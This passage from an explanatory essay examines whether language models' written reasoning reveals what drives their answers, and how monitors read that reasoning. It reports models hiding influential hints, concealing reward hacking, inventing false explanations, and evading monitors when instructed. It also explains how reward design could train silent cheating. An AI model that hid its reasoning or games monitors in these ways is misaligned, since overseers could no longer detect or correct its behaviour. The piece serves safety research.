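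Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief. In a further experiment, models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models with published weights. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them:

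7,161 / 10,276 = 0.697, or 69.7%

A second automatic grading method counted 8,485 acknowledgements in the same cases (82.6%). Young compared the two methods with each other but not with human judgements, so it is unclear which is more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests the gap arose because the hints were more explicit, the grading was more generous, and the model may have changed since Anthropic's study. These results vary too much for any single percentage to be a reliable estimate of how honest written reasoning is.

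Comparisons within Young's study are more useful because the grading was the same throughout. Results ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained little of the difference. Results also varied with the type of hint.

| Hint | Cases where it changed the answer | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
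| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models' written reasoning mentioned hints that resembled cheating more often than it mentioned social pressure. This is mildly encouraging for catching serious misconduct, although the reasoning still left out a stolen key in a fifth of the cases that involved one. It is less encouraging for detecting subtle influences, such as an applicant's name in a hiring decision.

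People who see only a model's final answer learn much less about how it decided than people who read its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer. Only the reasoning mentioned the hint in 55.4% of cases, only the answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%, which leaves 32.3% where both did. A reader would miss the hint in about two-thirds of cases by reading only the answers, compared with about 12% by reading only the reasoning.

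Written reasoning can also mislead when no hints are planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models reached some answers through blatantly illogical steps that they presented as sound. When the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to grade its own earlier work, it recognised the error in all 13 cases that people had confirmed. The researchers take this as a sign that the strongest models know they are making these errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions, so it may simply grade harshly.

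### Whether the omissions matter

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that no short text can list every influence on an answer, so a text that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. To support this, they had small models answer the same questions many times. When given a hint from a professor, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts.

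That figure overstates how often a monitor would catch the hint. A model that mentions the hint 13% of the time has a 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts. A monitor normally sees one attempt, so it would miss the hint 87% of the time. For hints hidden in metadata, extra attempts hardly helped.

Their other evidence is stronger. When they replaced reasoning that never mentioned the hint with three dots, the model's answer changed more than 20% of the time in many of their tests. So the reasoning had contributed to the answer, even though it left out the hint, which was important.

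METR went further and argued that most safety work should judge written reasoning by whether it contains enough information to catch the behaviour, rather than by its faithfulness. In August 2025, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* criticised Anthropic's earlier hint tests for using hints so simple that a model could act on them without writing anything. METR wrote 131 clues, some requiring calculation, and paired them with maths problems too hard for the models to solve or guess.

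In one of METR's illustrations, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it saw these numbers in a dream. The dream story is false, but the model writes out the arithmetic, so a reader can see how it reached 23. METR examined 21,272 responses in which the model needed written reasoning to work out the clue. Only three, or about one in 7,000, plausibly hid both the steps and the fact that there was a clue.

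METR also had OpenAI's o3 model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the other model had used one. o3 caught 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where misbehaviour is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses involved cheating, this detector would catch 99 and wrongly flag about 3,800 others, so only about one alarm in 39 would be real. That could still be good enough where a false alarm does little harm, for example if the developer can have the model try again.

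The test was also somewhat artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on them. METR acknowledges that the prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often.

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues instead that nobody should treat written reasoning as an explanation. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using written reasoning presented it as a way to make a model interpretable, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

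Both sides can be right, because they want the text for different purposes. A developer looking for sabotage can accept METR's standard, since the text may reveal a plan even if the motive it states is false. That standard isn't enough for the loan applicant whom Claude refused, because he needs to know what decided his case. If his religion affected the decision, a text that showed only sensible arithmetic about his debts would mislead him.

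### The July 2025 warning

METR's argument holds only while models keep writing readable reasoning. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere, warned that this might not last. They recommended monitoring the reasoning as an imperfect safety measure alongside others, and described several ways developers could undermine it.

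The most direct way to make a model's written reasoning unreliable as evidence is to train the model on the content of that reasoning. Developers can instead reward only the final result, whatever the model writes beforehand. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a coding test and loses half a point if its reasoning mentions cheating. Cheating openly earns 0.5, cheating silently earns 1, and failing honestly earns 0. Training would then favour silent cheating, and a monitor reading the reasoning would no longer see any mention of it. Amodei had the same worry about training models to produce reassuring activations.

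Training might also make written reasoning less reliable as evidence without targeting it directly. If developers train final answers to look good, the reasoning may change too, because many of the same weights produce both. If they reward only results, the reasoning could stop being ordinary English, since nothing in the training keeps it that way. New designs might also let models do more of their reasoning in activations, so they would need to write less.

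Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version if monitorability fell during training. They acknowledged that training on the reasoning text might sometimes improve safety enough to outweigh the loss of readability. They made no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but companies might then feel pressure to make the text look respectable.

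### How OpenAI measures what the reasoning reveals

OpenAI now publishes results on monitorability, which it defines as whether a monitor can infer particular properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. In each test, the monitor answers a question about what the model did, and OpenAI compares its answer with the correct one.

Some of the tests resemble Anthropic's experiment. OpenAI adds something like a hint and asks the monitor whether it influenced the answer. In others, OpenAI gives the model problems with very few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and asks the monitor which steps the model took. In the rest, OpenAI asks the monitor about a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats.

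OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of real cases that the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases that it clears)

A monitor that catches 80 of 100 real cases and clears 90 of 100 innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, because it clears no innocent cases. OpenAI calculates the score separately for monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or everything.

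*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an approach that takes fewer resources: a language model grades the text for legibility (how readable it is) and coverage (how much of the reasoning it contains). This is convenient for tracking changes between models, but a clear text that seems complete can still omit a hint. OpenAI's first kind of test is designed to detect such omissions.

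### Why Astra's reasoning revealed less

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap mostly closed.

In two tests, the written reasoning didn't show what had influenced the model's answers. In one, on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical argument. Anthropic found the same failure in 2025 when it gave models hints about the answers, and longer reasoning didn't fix it.

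A monitor that saw only Astra's actions and answers did better than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often cited what had influenced them. But a monitor that saw everything, including the written reasoning, generally did worse. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to.

Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may be about ten times as long as before, measured by the time a person would need. This weakens the argument from necessity. If a model doesn't need to write down its steps, a monitor may have only its actions to examine.

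OpenAI released Astra anyway, saying that in its alignment tests the model respected security and safety restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found low rates of misbehaviour but didn't consider them substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had only three days and because Astra wrote about being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting. OpenAI promised not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but did not name the limit.

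Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 warning. Much of the criticism concerned Astra's design, which reportedly uses looped Transformers. These pass activations through the same layers several times before producing a token, so the model can complete more steps without writing text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote the warning, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

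In November 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by an OpenAI team including Pachocki and Korbak, gave a fuller account of what makes models easier or harder to monitor through their written reasoning. It used two indirect measures: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes in that reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The paper calls these measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

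That makes Astra look less like an accident. If ordinary improvements in capability make a model harder to monitor, a company can avoid training on the reasoning text and still lose much of the text's value for monitoring.

### Written reasoning compared with activations

Reading the text is simple, but it takes compute. OpenAI has a monitor check all outside use of Astra that involves tools, and describes the compute required as significant. A linear probe on activations takes much less compute, since it only multiplies and adds numbers the model has already computed, but it needs labelled examples. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples, but it will usually take far more compute than reading the reasoning.

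Outsiders can study a model's written reasoning without access to its weights, provided the developer shares the reasoning. Apollo could see Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with an older model.

Activations contain more information than written reasoning, including things the model never writes, such as Claude's unstated awareness of tests, but the tools for reading them recover only part of it. A monitor that reads plain English can also detect a scheme nobody anticipated, whereas a probe responds only to what its training examples covered.

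It is harder to say which method is more reliable. METR's detector caught 99.3% of clue use and DeepMind's linear probe recognised harmful requests almost perfectly, but these are different tasks, and neither involved a capable model with a hidden aim of its own. A fair comparison would use both methods on the same conversations. Korbak and colleagues suggest a similar check, testing whether tools that examine the model's internals also flag the words a monitor relies on.

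In 2025, some researchers thought interpretability needed further breakthroughs before it could be a practical way to oversee AI agents. OpenAI is now investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to monitoring the chain of thought. It may need that alternative before anyone knows how often such tools miss misbehaviour that researchers didn't deliberately introduce.
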